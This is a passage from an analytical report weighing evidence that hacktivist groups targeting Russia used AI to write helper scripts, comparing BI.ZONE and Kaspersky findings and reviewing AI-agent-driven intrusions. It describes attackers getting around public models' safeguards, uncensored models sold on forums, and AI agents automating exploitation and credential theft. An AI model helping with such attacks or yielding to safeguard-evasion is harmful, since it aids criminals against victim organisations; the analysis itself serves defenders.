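For small helper scripts from late 2025, when AI coding tools were already in wide use, a reasonable starting probability is much higher than 1%. BI.ZONE estimates that under 1% of attacks on Russian companies in 2025 involved AI, and using that figure in the invented example would give a result of only about 6%. But the estimate is for whole attacks rather than individual tools, and it can include only the AI use that analysts noticed. If an attacker writes nine tools by hand and asks a chatbot for the tenth, analysts may never find out.

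On this reasoning, AI more likely than not wrote the account script and the hourly Linux script. Their published code has features beyond plain style that fit an LLM, and the account script in particular is hard to explain as a straight copy. The AnyDesk script is a closer call. A tutorial would explain the Go script about as well as a chatbot would. BI.ZONE may well be right about the reverse shell, but it has published nothing that would let a reader judge. There is no positive case for AI authorship of BlackReaperRAT, Milkyway or the Linux encryptor.

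### Slopoly and a script called "FULLY FIXED"

IBM's threat research team, X-Force, faced a similar problem in early 2026. *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a PowerShell script that the team found on a server during a ransomware attack by a group it calls Hive0163. The script, which the team named Slopoly, contacted the attackers' server every 30 seconds and carried out their commands. It helped them keep access to the infected server for more than a week. IBM therefore has a copy of the script from a victim's machine, which BI.ZONE doesn't report having for its AI-written scripts.

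The evidence on authorship is much the same, though. IBM points to extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurate variable names. More specifically, it notes an unused function called "Jitter", which may be left over from repeated requests to an LLM. It also notes that the comments call the script "polymorphic", meaning that it changes its own code to avoid detection, which it can't do. An LLM may describe a program as having a feature the user asked for without implementing it. A human criminal could exaggerate in the same way, especially when selling the program, but a comment that buyers might never read is an odd place to do it.

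Unused code is a weaker clue. By IBM's reasoning, the unused functions in BlackReaperRAT and the Linux encryptor could also be traces of an LLM, but BI.ZONE doesn't suggest this, and people often abandon half-finished features.

IBM calls Slopoly "likely" AI-generated but could not determine which model wrote it. It guesses from the code's quality that the model was a less advanced one. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and Dubniczky, 2025) describes a program trained to identify which model wrote a piece of JavaScript. The program was right 95.8% of the time with five candidate models and 88.5% with twenty, and it remained effective after comments were removed. But that experiment used only AI-written samples, and the correct model was always among the candidates, whereas an investigator with an unknown PowerShell script cannot be sure of either condition.

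A script from a June 2026 case has more distinctive signs of AI authorship. The security company Huntress investigated an intruder who used it to map a Windows network, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Uses Suspected AI-Generated PowerShell Script to Map Active Directory* (2026). It was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". It still contained placeholder text, printed its messages in four colours and tried five methods in turn to find the server that manages logins. It also produced a neatly formatted report of the stolen information, a feature the analysts thought an LLM had probably added unasked.

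A title like that suggests someone repeatedly asked a chatbot to fix the script. Such titles are much less common in ordinary administrators' scripts than clear variable names, so they better distinguish the two explanations. The title isn't conclusive either, since people also post "fully fixed" scripts on forums. If BI.ZONE found anything this specific on Forbidden Hyena's server, publishing it would have strengthened its case.

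### What would settle the question

The best evidence of AI use would be records of how the scripts were written, such as the attackers' prompts or a saved conversation in which an LLM produced the account script. Such records would leave little doubt, whereas finished code can only suggest how it was produced. A chatbot's reply pasted into a file by mistake would be nearly as good. Successive drafts can also help, so the broken script versions that Kaspersky found are of interest. BI.ZONE reports no prompts or chat logs.

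Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the American company Cisco, studied material that attackers had left behind from their use of AI. It found that most of the attackers persuaded models to help with malicious work without sophisticated tricks. That would be hard to learn from finished code, which doesn't show what the user asked for or whether the model first refused.

An AI provider may have even better evidence, because it can compare a suspicious program with the requests an account made and when they arrived. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude in what it called the first documented fully automated cyberattack (Axios, *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, 2025). Because the attackers were using its own model, Anthropic did not have to infer the use of AI from the style of the code.

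Such records may not exist for Forbidden Hyena, because anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no provider sees the requests. Even if a provider has the records, outsiders usually depend on its willingness to search them and publish the results. A simpler step would be for BI.ZONE to release the complete scripts, with passwords and addresses removed, so that other analysts could read the comments and look for public code the scripts might have been copied from.

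## Whether a second investigation confirms the findings, and who the group is

Kaspersky's June 2026 report is the main check on BI.ZONE's findings. BI.ZONE worked from archives and servers, while Kaspersky's analysts examined networks that attackers had broken into. They found the same trojan, a closely matching version of the ransomware, and scripts that looked AI-written. But Kaspersky attributes the trojan and the January ransomware attacks to 4BID, and its report does not mention BI.ZONE or Forbidden Hyena.

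### Inside the breached networks

Kaspersky's analysts were tracking 4BID when they noticed suspicious traces in a Russian organization's network. They looked for the same traces elsewhere and found other victims, mostly in Russia and Belarus.

Most of the break-ins began with ProxyShell, a set of flaws that let attackers take full control of a Microsoft Exchange mail server. Microsoft fixed the flaws in 2021, so an organization that had installed the updates would have been safe from this route. One group could easily use both ProxyShell, which needs no action from any employee, and the archives that BI.ZONE described, which work only if someone opens a file.

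Once inside, the attackers added a web shell, a page on the server that runs any command they send it. They then used scripts to install legitimate remote-access tools, including AnyDesk, Panorama9 (an IT monitoring and management program) and Microsoft's Dev Tunnels (which makes a computer reachable from the internet). One script hid Panorama9's icon and gave its background services names that resembled Windows updates. Another created a hidden user account, and a third removed that account once the attackers had what they wanted.

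Several groups had left traces in these networks. Kaspersky links BlackReaperRAT to 4BID, and another trojan, Warp RAT, to a group called Goffee. It associates a new ransomware program, ClearWater, with two more groups, Hakerskii Kit and C.A.S., based partly on the attackers' public statements. Hakerskii Kit claimed an attack on a Russian factory and publicly thanked C.A.S. for its help, and ClearWater turned up in the factory's network.

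Kaspersky attributes these findings to hacktivists with a "medium level of confidence". Analysts generally use such phrases when the evidence supports a conclusion that could still be wrong. Kaspersky does not explain why it attributes BlackReaperRAT to 4BID in particular, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

### How closely the findings match

| Evidence | BI.ZONE | Kaspersky | Value as a link |
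|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout Locker | New version from January 2026, renamed Milkyway | Updated version in attacks of late January 2026 | Strong |
| BlackReaperRAT | Downloaded by files in the group's archives, December 2025 | Several samples in a breached Russian network | Fairly strong |
| AnyDesk script | On the group's server | On victims' computers | Weak |
| Sliver | Implants on two servers | Implants on victims' computers | Weak |
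| Server addresses | Two tool servers, plus others used by the malware | Eight addresses | None in common |

The ransomware is the closest match. In both accounts, a program on the user's desktop called WindowsSystemHelper displays the ransom note, and two startup shortcuts with identical names launch it. Two developers are unlikely to have chosen all these names independently. But Kaspersky doesn't use the name Milkyway, and its samples carry differing notes, so the companies may have examined different versions of one program.

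Both scripts install AnyDesk, but they work differently. The one BI.ZONE describes displays the computer's AnyDesk number on the screen. The one Kaspersky describes first checks for administrator rights and an existing copy of AnyDesk, then sends the number to the attackers' server. It could be an improved version of the script BI.ZONE describes, since Kaspersky says the attackers had refined the AnyDesk script they used earlier, but the two could also be unrelated, because installing AnyDesk is a common task.

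Sliver is a still weaker link, since anyone can download it. The attackers also packaged it differently in the two cases. The implants BI.ZONE found were programs scrambled with garble, while Kaspersky found an encrypted copy that a separate loader placed directly in memory.

The absence of a common server counts slightly against a link, but only slightly, because attackers replace servers often.

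Comparing the files themselves would give much better evidence, but the published lists don't allow it. Both companies identify files by checksums, short values calculated from a file's contents, but BI.ZONE published them in the SHA-256 format and Kaspersky in the older MD5 format. The same file has a different value in each format, and converting one to the other requires the file. Kaspersky's list also has no heading for BlackReaperRAT or Blackout Locker, although it includes a few unnamed scripts. An analyst with both companies' files could check in minutes whether any are identical.

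### Are 4BID and Forbidden Hyena the same group?

Neither company is known to have said publicly that they are describing the same group. The closest is BI.ZONE's technical report, which compares the new ransomware with a sample in "the Kaspersky research". This shows that BI.ZONE recognized the program from Kaspersky's work, but not that the two companies agree about who was using it.

The main evidence for a close connection is that Forbidden Hyena and 4BID both had the same two custom programs, BlackReaperRAT and Blackout Locker. BI.ZONE described BlackReaperRAT as previously undocumented, and neither company reports anyone selling it. Both also had an updated Blackout Locker in the same month, for use against targets in the same country. The simplest explanation is that Forbidden Hyena and 4BID are two names for one group.

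The names also hint at a link between Forbidden Hyena and 4BID. "4BID" sounds like "forbid" when read aloud in English, and BI.ZONE seems to have based labels on groups' own names before. It has written about similarities between Twelfth Hyena and Gambling Hyena, and Kaspersky has done the same for groups called Twelve and BlackJack, which look like the same pair. If BI.ZONE chose "Forbidden" in the same way, it already had 4BID in mind when it named the cluster. BI.ZONE has not explained the name, so this is only a guess.

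Security companies often acknowledge each other's names for groups. The Hacker News' *PhantomCore Exploits TrueConf Vulnerabilities to Breach Russian Networks* (2026) lists Head Mare and Rainbow Hyena, Kaspersky's and BI.ZONE's names, as aliases of the pro-Ukrainian group PhantomCore. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q1 2026* (2026), a review by Kaspersky's industrial security team, gives Bloody Wolf as another name for the group it calls Stan Ghouls. Kaspersky didn't do the same for 4BID in June, though BI.ZONE's English release had been out for three months. Kaspersky may have had doubts, or nobody may have thought to include the other name.

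#### Other ways to share a tool

Separate groups can end up with the same tools by working together. In May 2026, Kaspersky reported that the hacktivist group BO Team used some of the same tools and infrastructure as Head Mare. The Record's *Pro-Ukraine BO Team and Head Mare hackers appear to team up* adds that both groups' control systems were running on the same compromised machine. Kaspersky still treated them as two groups that were at least coordinating their attacks. According to CNews' *Разбор полетов BO Team* (2026), Kaspersky raised the possibility that Head Mare got into a network by phishing and BO Team then installed its own malware.

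Groups also pass on access to victims' networks. BI.ZONE believes Insolent Hyena bought such access from other attackers or received it free (*Hacktivists turn to other clusters to enhance attacks*, 2026). Investigators in such a network would find both groups' tools even if the groups had never worked together on an attack. The traces of several groups at the first victim Kaspersky describes therefore may not mean that those groups worked together.

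Imitation is another possibility. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, in late 2025 the Russian security company F6 investigated attackers who used the methods of a group called Sticky Werewolf and its name as a password. F6 called them PseudoSticky because differences in their servers and malware suggested deliberate mimicry. An imitator could just as easily reuse the file names in Blackout Locker, though copying a whole working program would require obtaining or rebuilding it.

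Blackout Locker may have circulated among several groups from early on. Kaspersky's June report refers to an earlier report in Russian, which covered cooperation between hacktivist groups and featured the ransomware. That earlier report may be the research that Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q4 2025* (2026) lists under "Coordinated cyberattacks by pro-Ukrainian groups". If several groups had the ransomware by the end of 2025, its appearance in two investigations a month later is weaker evidence that they concern the same people.

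BI.ZONE requires strong evidence before merging clusters. Vortex Werewolf and Core Werewolf attacked similar targets, used military-themed documents as bait and relied on the same kind of encrypted remote login, but BI.ZONE kept them separate, saying it lacked the data to be sure they were the same group.

Even so, 4BID and Forbidden Hyena are probably the same group, or two groups with a developer or some members in common. Sharing two custom programs in the same few weeks is hard to explain by chance or imitation, and two groups that cooperated closely enough to share both would differ little from a single group. Defenders can prepare for the same tools either way. Anyone counting attacks or groups needs to be more careful, because adding Kaspersky's cases to BI.ZONE's could count some of them twice.

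### Broken scripts and Ukrainian comments

Kaspersky found dozens of scripts in breached networks and says that several show "telltale signs of AI generation". The location is its most important addition to the AI claim, because BI.ZONE reported AI-written scripts only from a server. Kaspersky doesn't list the signs, so readers can't compare them with the four that BI.ZONE gave.

Kaspersky also found that some of the compromised systems contained several versions of the same script, a few of which did not work at all. It attributes this to AI-generated code, which it says usually fails at first and needs manual fixes. Xakep, reporting on the investigation, says more cautiously that this may point to AI.

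Broken code is weak evidence of AI by itself, because people write it too. The failed versions are better evidence of how the attackers worked, since someone was apparently testing scripts on victims' computers instead of their own. File names in Kaspersky's list are consistent with such testing. Five different files have names from one series, apparently for the Dev Tunnels script. Four of the names include "test", and three of those misspell "multiple". A person probably typed these names, since LLMs rarely misspell common words, but an LLM could still have written the contents.

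Comparing the successive versions would be more informative, because a chatbot asked to repair a script often rewrites much of it, including parts that already worked, while a person in a hurry tends to change a line or two. Kaspersky has not published the versions, so only its own analysts can make this comparison.

Kaspersky is more definite about another file, an installer for a simple remote-control program called BlackSalt. It says the attackers "clearly" put the installer together with AI tools, but doesn't say the same about BlackSalt itself. BI.ZONE similarly linked AI to the helper scripts but not to the trojan.

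The two companies interpret unobfuscated code differently. Kaspersky found no obfuscation in ClearWater, whose developers had also left in debugging information. It attributed this to sloppiness or a lack of skill and did not mention AI. BI.ZONE counted the lack of obfuscation and the debug messages among its signs of AI authorship. Each company may be right about its own files, but the contrast shows how much the interpretation depends on the analyst.

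#### What the language of the comments suggests

Many of the scripts look like those of ordinary administrators, and Kaspersky says the only real giveaway is comments in Ukrainian. The BlackSalt installer also has Ukrainian comments.

These comments are better evidence about the author than about the use of AI. An LLM usually comments code in the language of the request, so they could mean that someone asked for the scripts in Ukrainian. But a Ukrainian-speaking programmer working without AI would leave the same comments. An attacker who wanted to look Ukrainian would too, and a chatbot makes that very easy. It is still more likely that the author speaks Ukrainian, because the attackers mostly chose Russian and Belarusian targets and had little reason to plant false clues in files they tried to delete.

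BI.ZONE says the scripts it examined contain many comments but does not say in which language. If they are also in Ukrainian, that would strengthen the link between the two investigations. The company could disclose the language without publishing any of the code.

#### Whose scripts were they?

Kaspersky cannot say which group wrote the scripts. The AnyDesk script sends its results to a server that, according to the report, could belong to 4BID, Hakerskii Kit or C.A.S. All the Sliver implants in the investigation contacted the same server. The scripts for Panorama9 appeared alongside BlackReaperRAT in one network and alongside ClearWater in others, so they don't identify a single group either.

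Goffee is another candidate. In October 2026, according to CNews, F6 named it among nine state-aligned groups that had used AI in attacks on Russian companies that year. 4BID's absence from the list means little, because 4BID is a hacktivist group and the list covers only groups that F6 considers state-aligned.

Kaspersky's findings therefore support a broader claim than BI.ZONE's. Attackers in this circle of groups very probably used AI to write some of their scripts and ran those scripts in real networks. The evidence that Forbidden Hyena's own members did so still comes mostly from the files that BI.ZONE found.

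### How independent are the two companies?

The agreement on the trojan and the ransomware is valuable because the two investigations started from different evidence. One company could have misjudged a file on a server, but both companies are much less likely to have wrongly concluded that attackers were using these programs against Russian organizations.

The companies did read each other's work, though. BI.ZONE used Kaspersky's earlier research to recognize Blackout Locker, and Kaspersky calls the trojan BlackReaperRAT, the name BI.ZONE's researchers gave it. The trojan stores its identifier in a file named "BlackReaper", so Kaspersky could have arrived at part of the name independently, but it probably took the full name from BI.ZONE's report.

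Kaspersky's judgement about AI may not be fully independent either. When Izvestia published BI.ZONE's finding in February, it also quoted Vladislav Tushkanov, who leads a machine-learning research group at Kaspersky. He discussed AI-made malware from a different group, Librarian Likho, and did not comment on Forbidden Hyena. Kaspersky's staff could easily have learned of BI.ZONE's claim months before the June report, and analysts who expect AI-written scripts may be more likely to find them.

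Both companies also sell security to Russian organizations. In its Russian statement about the June findings, which CNews carried, Kaspersky recommends a series of its own products. As competitors, the companies have some reason to correct each other's mistakes, but less reason to question the idea that hacktivists are becoming more dangerous, since both benefit when customers believe it.

A study by analysts outside Russia would be a better check, but none is known for BlackReaperRAT or the new Blackout Locker. Coverage abroad is mostly summary, such as Apostol's *Hacktivist Groups 4BID, Hakerskii Kit, and C.A.S. Broaden Attack Geography, Report Says*, which relays Kaspersky's findings.

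### From ideology to extortion

Both companies think hacktivists are increasingly after money. BI.ZONE's main figure is that the share of ideology-driven attacks fell from 20% to 12% during 2025.

An earlier release makes the 12% figure harder to interpret. In July 2025, BI.ZONE reported that hacktivists were behind 20% of attacks in the first half of the year, up from 14% a year before. The 20% counts attacks by type of group, and BI.ZONE also reported that a growing number of these groups demanded ransoms. The March 2026 release seems to use the same 20% as a measure of motive. If the 12% also counts attacks by type of group, hacktivists carried out a smaller share of attacks, but the figure doesn't measure their motives. If it counts attacks by motive, the two figures aren't comparable.

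A share can also fall because other attacks increase. If hacktivists carried out 20 of 100 attacks in the first half of the year and 20 of 167 in the second, their share would drop from 20% to 12% although they were just as active. Their actual share was 14% in early 2024, so the 20% may also have been a temporary peak.

Individual groups provide better evidence of the change. F6 says PhantomCore began in 2022 by stealing and destroying data, then from 2024 moved towards encrypting victims' systems for profit. Kaspersky's *Notes of cyber inspector* describes "dual-purpose groups" that may demand a ransom from one victim, destroy another's data and leak a third's to the media.

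An attack can also have both political and financial motives, since a ransom hurts a Russian company and pays for the next operation. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Toy Ghouls group seeks money but attacks only Russian organizations, and F6 has seen it working with pro-Ukrainian groups. Forbidden Hyena's ransom demands are therefore consistent with either motive or both.

#### The victims abroad

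Kaspersky takes the victims it found in Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, Syria and Egypt as a sign that the group is shifting towards making money. According to CNews, the victims included government bodies, medical institutions and aviation organizations. Attacking an Egyptian hospital has no obvious use in a campaign against Russia, so profit is a natural explanation.

But Kaspersky reports no ransom demand from any of these victims. The tools it describes at the Kazakh aviation company and the Egyptian hospital are for gaining and keeping access, and would suit spies or people planning to sell that access just as well. The attackers may also have chosen some victims because they were easy to break into. Attackers commonly scan the internet for vulnerable Exchange servers, which can turn up in any country.

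It is also unclear which group was responsible. Kaspersky does not report BlackReaperRAT in the foreign networks it describes, and the servers that link those networks to the Russian cases may have belonged to any of several groups.

The 4BID member's remark that attacking Russia is no longer profitable is therefore the only direct statement of motive. Kaspersky doesn't say when or where the member made it. Taken at face value, it means that at least one person in the group had expected to make money from Russian victims. It could also be a joke, an excuse for a failed campaign or an attempt to make Russian organizations less cautious. They have little reason to become less cautious because of it, since most of the compromised networks Kaspersky found belonged to Russian or Belarusian organizations.

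## How much AI helped the attackers

AI-written code on an attacker's server may have been essential to an attack, or it may only have saved the attacker a little time. To judge which, it helps to ask what the code did, how much effort it would have taken to write or copy it without AI, whether it worked, and whether the attack could have gone ahead without the code.

The answers also help show whether AI only saves time for skilled attackers or also enables attacks by people who previously lacked the skill. If it only saves time, existing groups can attack more often. If it replaces skill, defenders will also face new groups, and organizations that were too difficult for amateurs to attack will become vulnerable to them.

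### The five small tools

The table applies the four questions to each tool that BI.ZONE attributes to AI. The times are rough estimates for an experienced system administrator, since nobody has measured them.

| Tool | What it did | Cost without AI | Did it work? | Did the attack depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account script | Created a Windows administrator account with SSH keys | A few hours | Probably not on Russian-language Windows | No, the attackers had other ways to keep access |
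| AnyDesk script | Installed AnyDesk and set a password | Under an hour | The printed version would probably fail | No, an operator could install AnyDesk by hand |
| Go script | Installed a compiler | Minutes | Unknown | No |
| Reverse shell | Gave the attackers a command line | A few hours, less if copied | Unknown | No, Netcat and Sliver can do the same |
| Script that fetches Sliver | Downloaded and started the Linux implant | An hour or two | The printed code looks workable | Only for convenience |

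There is little evidence on whether the tools worked, because BI.ZONE does not report a successful run of any of them. In the code BI.ZONE published, the account script refers to the Windows administrators' group by its English name. Russian-language Windows has a Russian name for that group, so there the script would create the new user without making it an administrator. The attackers may have used the script only on English-language servers, or they may never have tried it.

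The AnyDesk script gives the download folder in a form that PowerShell doesn't understand, so the download would probably fail. BI.ZONE altered parts of its code samples before publishing them and may have introduced this error. But Kaspersky also found broken scripts in breached networks, so the error may have been in the original script.

The reverse shell duplicates tools that were on the same server, but it had the advantage of being new. Security software can recognize the public copies of Netcat, but security companies had probably never seen this program before. If attackers can ask a chatbot for a new version whenever security software learns to detect the old one, they could keep this advantage. BI.ZONE does not say how well security products detected the shell, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

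An experienced administrator could probably have written all five tools in a day or two, and could have found public versions of most of them sooner. Without the five tools, the group would still have had its archives, BlackReaperRAT, Sliver, the password script and both encryptors, but would have done more of the setup by hand.

This comparison covers only the files BI.ZONE found, but AI can also help attackers without leaving files. For example, an attacker might ask a chatbot to explain an error message, translate a document or suggest what to try next. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) examines how attackers use AI at each stage of an operation. Most of the malicious use Microsoft has observed involves producing text, code or media, including phishing messages and summaries of stolen data. BI.ZONE reports nothing of this kind for Forbidden Hyena, but it would have been hard to detect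 from a server full of tools.

### "Quite standard and primitive"

Oleg Skulkin called the AI solutions available to attackers "quite standard and primitive", and the description fits the scripts. They automate ordinary administrative work and contain nothing that would be new to a security analyst.

The scripts' simplicity reflects the task more than the limits of AI. Even the most capable model will write a simple script when asked to install AnyDesk, so the attackers may have used either a weak model or a strong one. Cisco Talos found that skilled attackers were able to build sophisticated tools with AI.

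Skulkin forecast more frequent and sophisticated attacks. BI.ZONE's release cites only a general trend as evidence, but later reports from Google and Microsoft support much of the forecast for attacks elsewhere.

### What attackers discuss and buy

In June 2026, BI.ZONE published *Dark AI*, a study of more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground forums and similar sites. More than 77% of the posts discussed ways to get around the safeguards in public AI models. BI.ZONE says the code people get this way usually contains errors and does not run, although someone with enough skill can combine the usable fragments into a working program.

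Another 22% of the posts were about models without such safeguards. About 30% of these products are repackaged public models, and the rest are open models trained further to produce malicious material. Some are free, and others cost $6 to $990 a month. A month of the cheapest paid product costs less than an hour of a programmer's time in many countries, so price would not have stopped a group that wanted a few helper scripts.

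BI.ZONE tested the most popular of these unrestricted models, and none produced a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts were well structured overall, but important parts were broken or only half worked, and the worst scripts didn't start. Skulkin concluded that the models speed up routine work for experienced attackers but cannot make up for a beginner's lack of knowledge. Malware buyers and sellers seem to agree to some extent, because some developers now advertise that humans wrote their code.

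These tests are BI.ZONE's best evidence about beginners, but the company does not name the models, list the tasks or say how many attempts it made. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a tool, since a model that cannot write a complete trojan may still write a good script for creating a user account. The tests are therefore consistent with the findings about Forbidden Hyena, whose AI-written files are all small.

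The tests also covered only unrestricted models. Attackers who can get what they want from a leading public model have a better tool, and the 77% figure suggests that most of those who post would prefer to use one. Posts are an imperfect guide to what attackers actually do, though, because people who are stuck have more reason to post than people who have found a reliable method.

The remaining 1% or so of posts dealt with using AI throughout an attack. Discussion of evading safeguards peaked in December 2025 and January 2026, the same two months in which BI.ZONE studied Forbidden Hyena's activity. BI.ZONE attributes the peak to the release of several major models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Nothing connects the group to these discussions, but its members could easily have found advice.

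### Can beginners now carry out complex attacks?

Two of the experts in Izvestia's February article expected AI to help a wider range of people carry out attacks. Vladislav Tushkanov of Kaspersky said attackers were automating more and more steps of their attacks, which could make the attacks more effective and lower the barrier to entry. He gave the example of Librarian Likho, which used AI-made malware against Russian aviation and radio companies in late 2025.

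Tushkanov's example shows a group using AI in targeted attacks on industry, but it is weaker evidence that AI makes attacks easier for beginners. He does not describe the group's members as beginners or say that they would have failed without AI, and he says only that automation "potentially" lowers the barrier.

Polina Sokol of the Russian security company Solar went further, saying, in Izvestia's paraphrase, that even novice hackers can already carry out complex attacks. She mentioned faked calls, autonomous agents, and attackers who ask AI for separate pieces of code, such as one that steals browser passwords, and assemble them into a trojan. Izvestia gives no named case or figures from her to support this.

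Her trojan example is close to what BI.ZONE described in June, but she and BI.ZONE reach opposite conclusions. BI.ZONE thinks assembling the pieces takes skill. This seems right for the models it tested, since someone has to notice that a piece doesn't work, find out why and make it fit the others. A better model can do more of this itself, so the disagreement is partly about which models attackers use.

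Cisco Talos found that beginners could create malicious tools with AI, but that these tools had limited capabilities and success, while advanced users achieved far more. AI therefore helped both groups, but it may have widened the gap between them by helping the advanced users more.

By November 2026, Sokol's view had stronger support than Izvestia's article gave it. ARTEX, a free program for automated security testing that appeared in July, lets a user name a target and leave much of the planning and execution to AI agents, programs that use an LLM to choose and carry out a series of steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that ARTEX had allowed criminals with few resources to carry out complex attacks.

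An attacker with few resources can still be skilled, however. ARTEX could let a capable programmer working alone do the work of a team. Infosecurity Magazine also names several Chinese and North Korean state groups among ARTEX's users, and these groups are experienced.

Cost can also be a barrier, at least for attacks that use AI agents, because an agent that works for hours makes many more requests to a model than someone who wants a short script. Google calls the cost of the best models and the computers to run them one of the main obstacles for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers steal access instead. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports cases in which fraudulent charges to a victim's account passed $100,000 in a day.

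### Was full automation out of reach?

In June 2026, BI.ZONE also wrote that full automation of cyberattacks "remains out of reach" and that even the most advanced models could not yet carry out an attack on their own. It said that the tools on underground forums could plan every stage of an attack, but that the attack would probably fail unless the operator understood the results and could continue it manually.

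The claim was doubtful at the time. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed an attack in which its model carried out most of the work and people made only a few important decisions. Microsoft's annual security report, which covers the year to June 2026, describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took control of an entire simulated company network in a 32-step attack. The network had no defenders, so the test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) adds that the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack came in early July, about two weeks after BI.ZONE's statement.

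#### September: stolen logins in six hours

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attacker, probably after money, who used AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed errors as they arose and switched network addresses without manual help. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* explains that the attacker had first broken into an organization's cloud systems and then supplied a prompt and a set of instructions. Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets. Its investigators were already working on the case in June.

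#### November: from a software update to a break-in

Two months later, Google reported that attackers had automated finding and exploiting software flaws, with no human involved. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that Google found on an exposed server. When a software maker released a security update, the system compared the old and new code, worked out which flaw the update fixed, and wrote and ran a program to exploit it. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first example Google had found of attackers automating the whole process of gaining access. People had still built the system and connected it to several LLMs. The process Google describes ends with the break-in, and the server held separate scripts for later stages.

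#### December: an internet provider

On 1 December, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) described an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The attackers reached customer records about seven minutes after the first known command, and within 13 minutes had planted web shells on three more servers. When something such as a firewall blocked their outbound connections, they set up another route within minutes. Microsoft traced the operation to a server running CyberStrikeAI, an AI program for security testing.

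Microsoft could not establish how the attackers and the AI divided the work, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* also reports that the evidence does not establish that the attack was fully autonomous. Microsoft infers AI's role partly from the detour, which nobody could have prepared in advance. A skilled person might also have built it quickly, but the speed is easier to explain if AI did at least some of the work.

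#### How well BI.ZONE's claim has held up

In all three cases, people set up the systems, and in September the attacker also made the first break-in. If "full automation" means that nobody does anything from choosing the victim to collecting the money, these cases do not disprove BI.ZONE's claim. But that is a demanding standard, and whether an attack meets it matters little to a victim who has minutes to respond. The cases do undermine BI.ZONE's more practical point, that an attack will stall unless a knowledgeable operator moves it along. In Google's cases, the agents handled their own errors, and the November system went from a published update to a break-in without anyone approving each step.

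None of this shows that Forbidden Hyena used anything similar. The scripts on its server are finished files that a person has to run, except for the Linux script that the computer runs every hour. They contain no AI model and no decision logic beyond simple checks, so the attacker still has to choose the next step.

### A closer comparison: Armored Likho

A group that Kaspersky calls Armored Likho used AI in a way closer to what BI.ZONE found. Kaspersky reported on the group in early July 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *AI-Generated Malware Powers New Armored Likho APT Campaign*). The group attacks government bodies and electricity companies in Russia, Kazakhstan and Brazil. Its main tool, BusySnake Stealer, collects passwords, documents and other data, and its developers protect it with commercial obfuscation software. Kaspersky attributes the small loaders that install this tool to AI because their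 code contains long comments and emoji bullet points.

The answer to the four questions is different for Armored Likho's loaders. They opened a decoy document, downloaded the programs that BusySnake needed and started BusySnake, and Kaspersky has confirmed victims in all three countries. The attack needed some kind of loader to get BusySnake onto the victim's computer. But Armored Likho had already written similar programs in the programming language Rust, so it could probably have written these loaders without AI.

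AI helped the group vary its loaders. Security companies learn to recognize a loader soon after attackers start sending it out, and writing a new one with AI takes little effort. Kaspersky says that the AI-written loaders make it harder to tell who is behind an attack and give the group more ways in. Forbidden Hyena benefits from new loaders in every campaign, whereas it could write an account script once and use it for years.

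Both groups seem to have used AI for small, replaceable programs and, as far as anyone has shown, written their main malware themselves. Mistakes matter most in the main malware, because attackers can lose access to a network if their trojan crashes or is detected, while a faulty AnyDesk script only delays an operator by a few minutes.

### Time saved or skill replaced

The evidence is consistent with Forbidden Hyena having some skill and using AI to save a little time. The group had a custom trojan, updated ransomware and a script for stealing passwords, and no analyst has attributed any of these to AI. People who could make or obtain such tools, and use them, could also have created a user account without AI's help. Microsoft described much the same pattern in March 2026, calling AI a "force multiplier" while people chose the targets and decided how to use the tools.

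None of the five tools gave the attackers something they needed and couldn't otherwise get, so AI did not replace skill. This conclusion would change if AI turned out to have written BlackReaperRAT or the encryptors, because the group's attacks depended on them and they would have taken much longer to develop.

But the group's members may not all be equally skilled. One developer may have written the trojan while less experienced members broke into networks and moved around in them. One of these members could well have needed a chatbot to write the Linux script, even if a colleague could have written it quickly. Someone who knows Windows well might also have turned to AI for an unfamiliar Linux task. In either case, AI would have let one person do something new without giving the group an ability it lacked.

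## Whether AI-assisted attacks really doubled

BI.ZONE's analysts probably recognized AI in nearly twice as many attacks in 2025 as in 2024, though such attacks remained rare, at no more than 1% of the total. Izvestia's February article opened with a broader claim, about Russia's critical infrastructure. BI.ZONE's announcements don't show how much of the rise came from attackers using AI more and how much from analysts noticing it more.

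### Where the 93% comes from

Izvestia first said the increase was in attacks on critical infrastructure, then said it was a 93% increase in attacks on Russian companies, crediting unnamed security companies. BI.ZONE's announcement that day, as published by CNews, includes the 1% figure but not the 93%.

The number appears again in a BI.ZONE release, also published on CNews, about malware activity in February and early March. There it refers to attacks using AI in general over the past year, without specifying a country or type of victim. In June, BI.ZONE applied it only to targeted attacks, which usually means attacks on victims chosen in advance.

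Two companies are unlikely to have separately arrived at exactly 93%, so BI.ZONE is very probably Izvestia's source. If so, four different descriptions refer to the same measurement, and they can't all be exact.

None of these texts explains the calculation. The *Dark AI* study that accompanied the June release counts posts, not attacks, so it is unlikely to be the source.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

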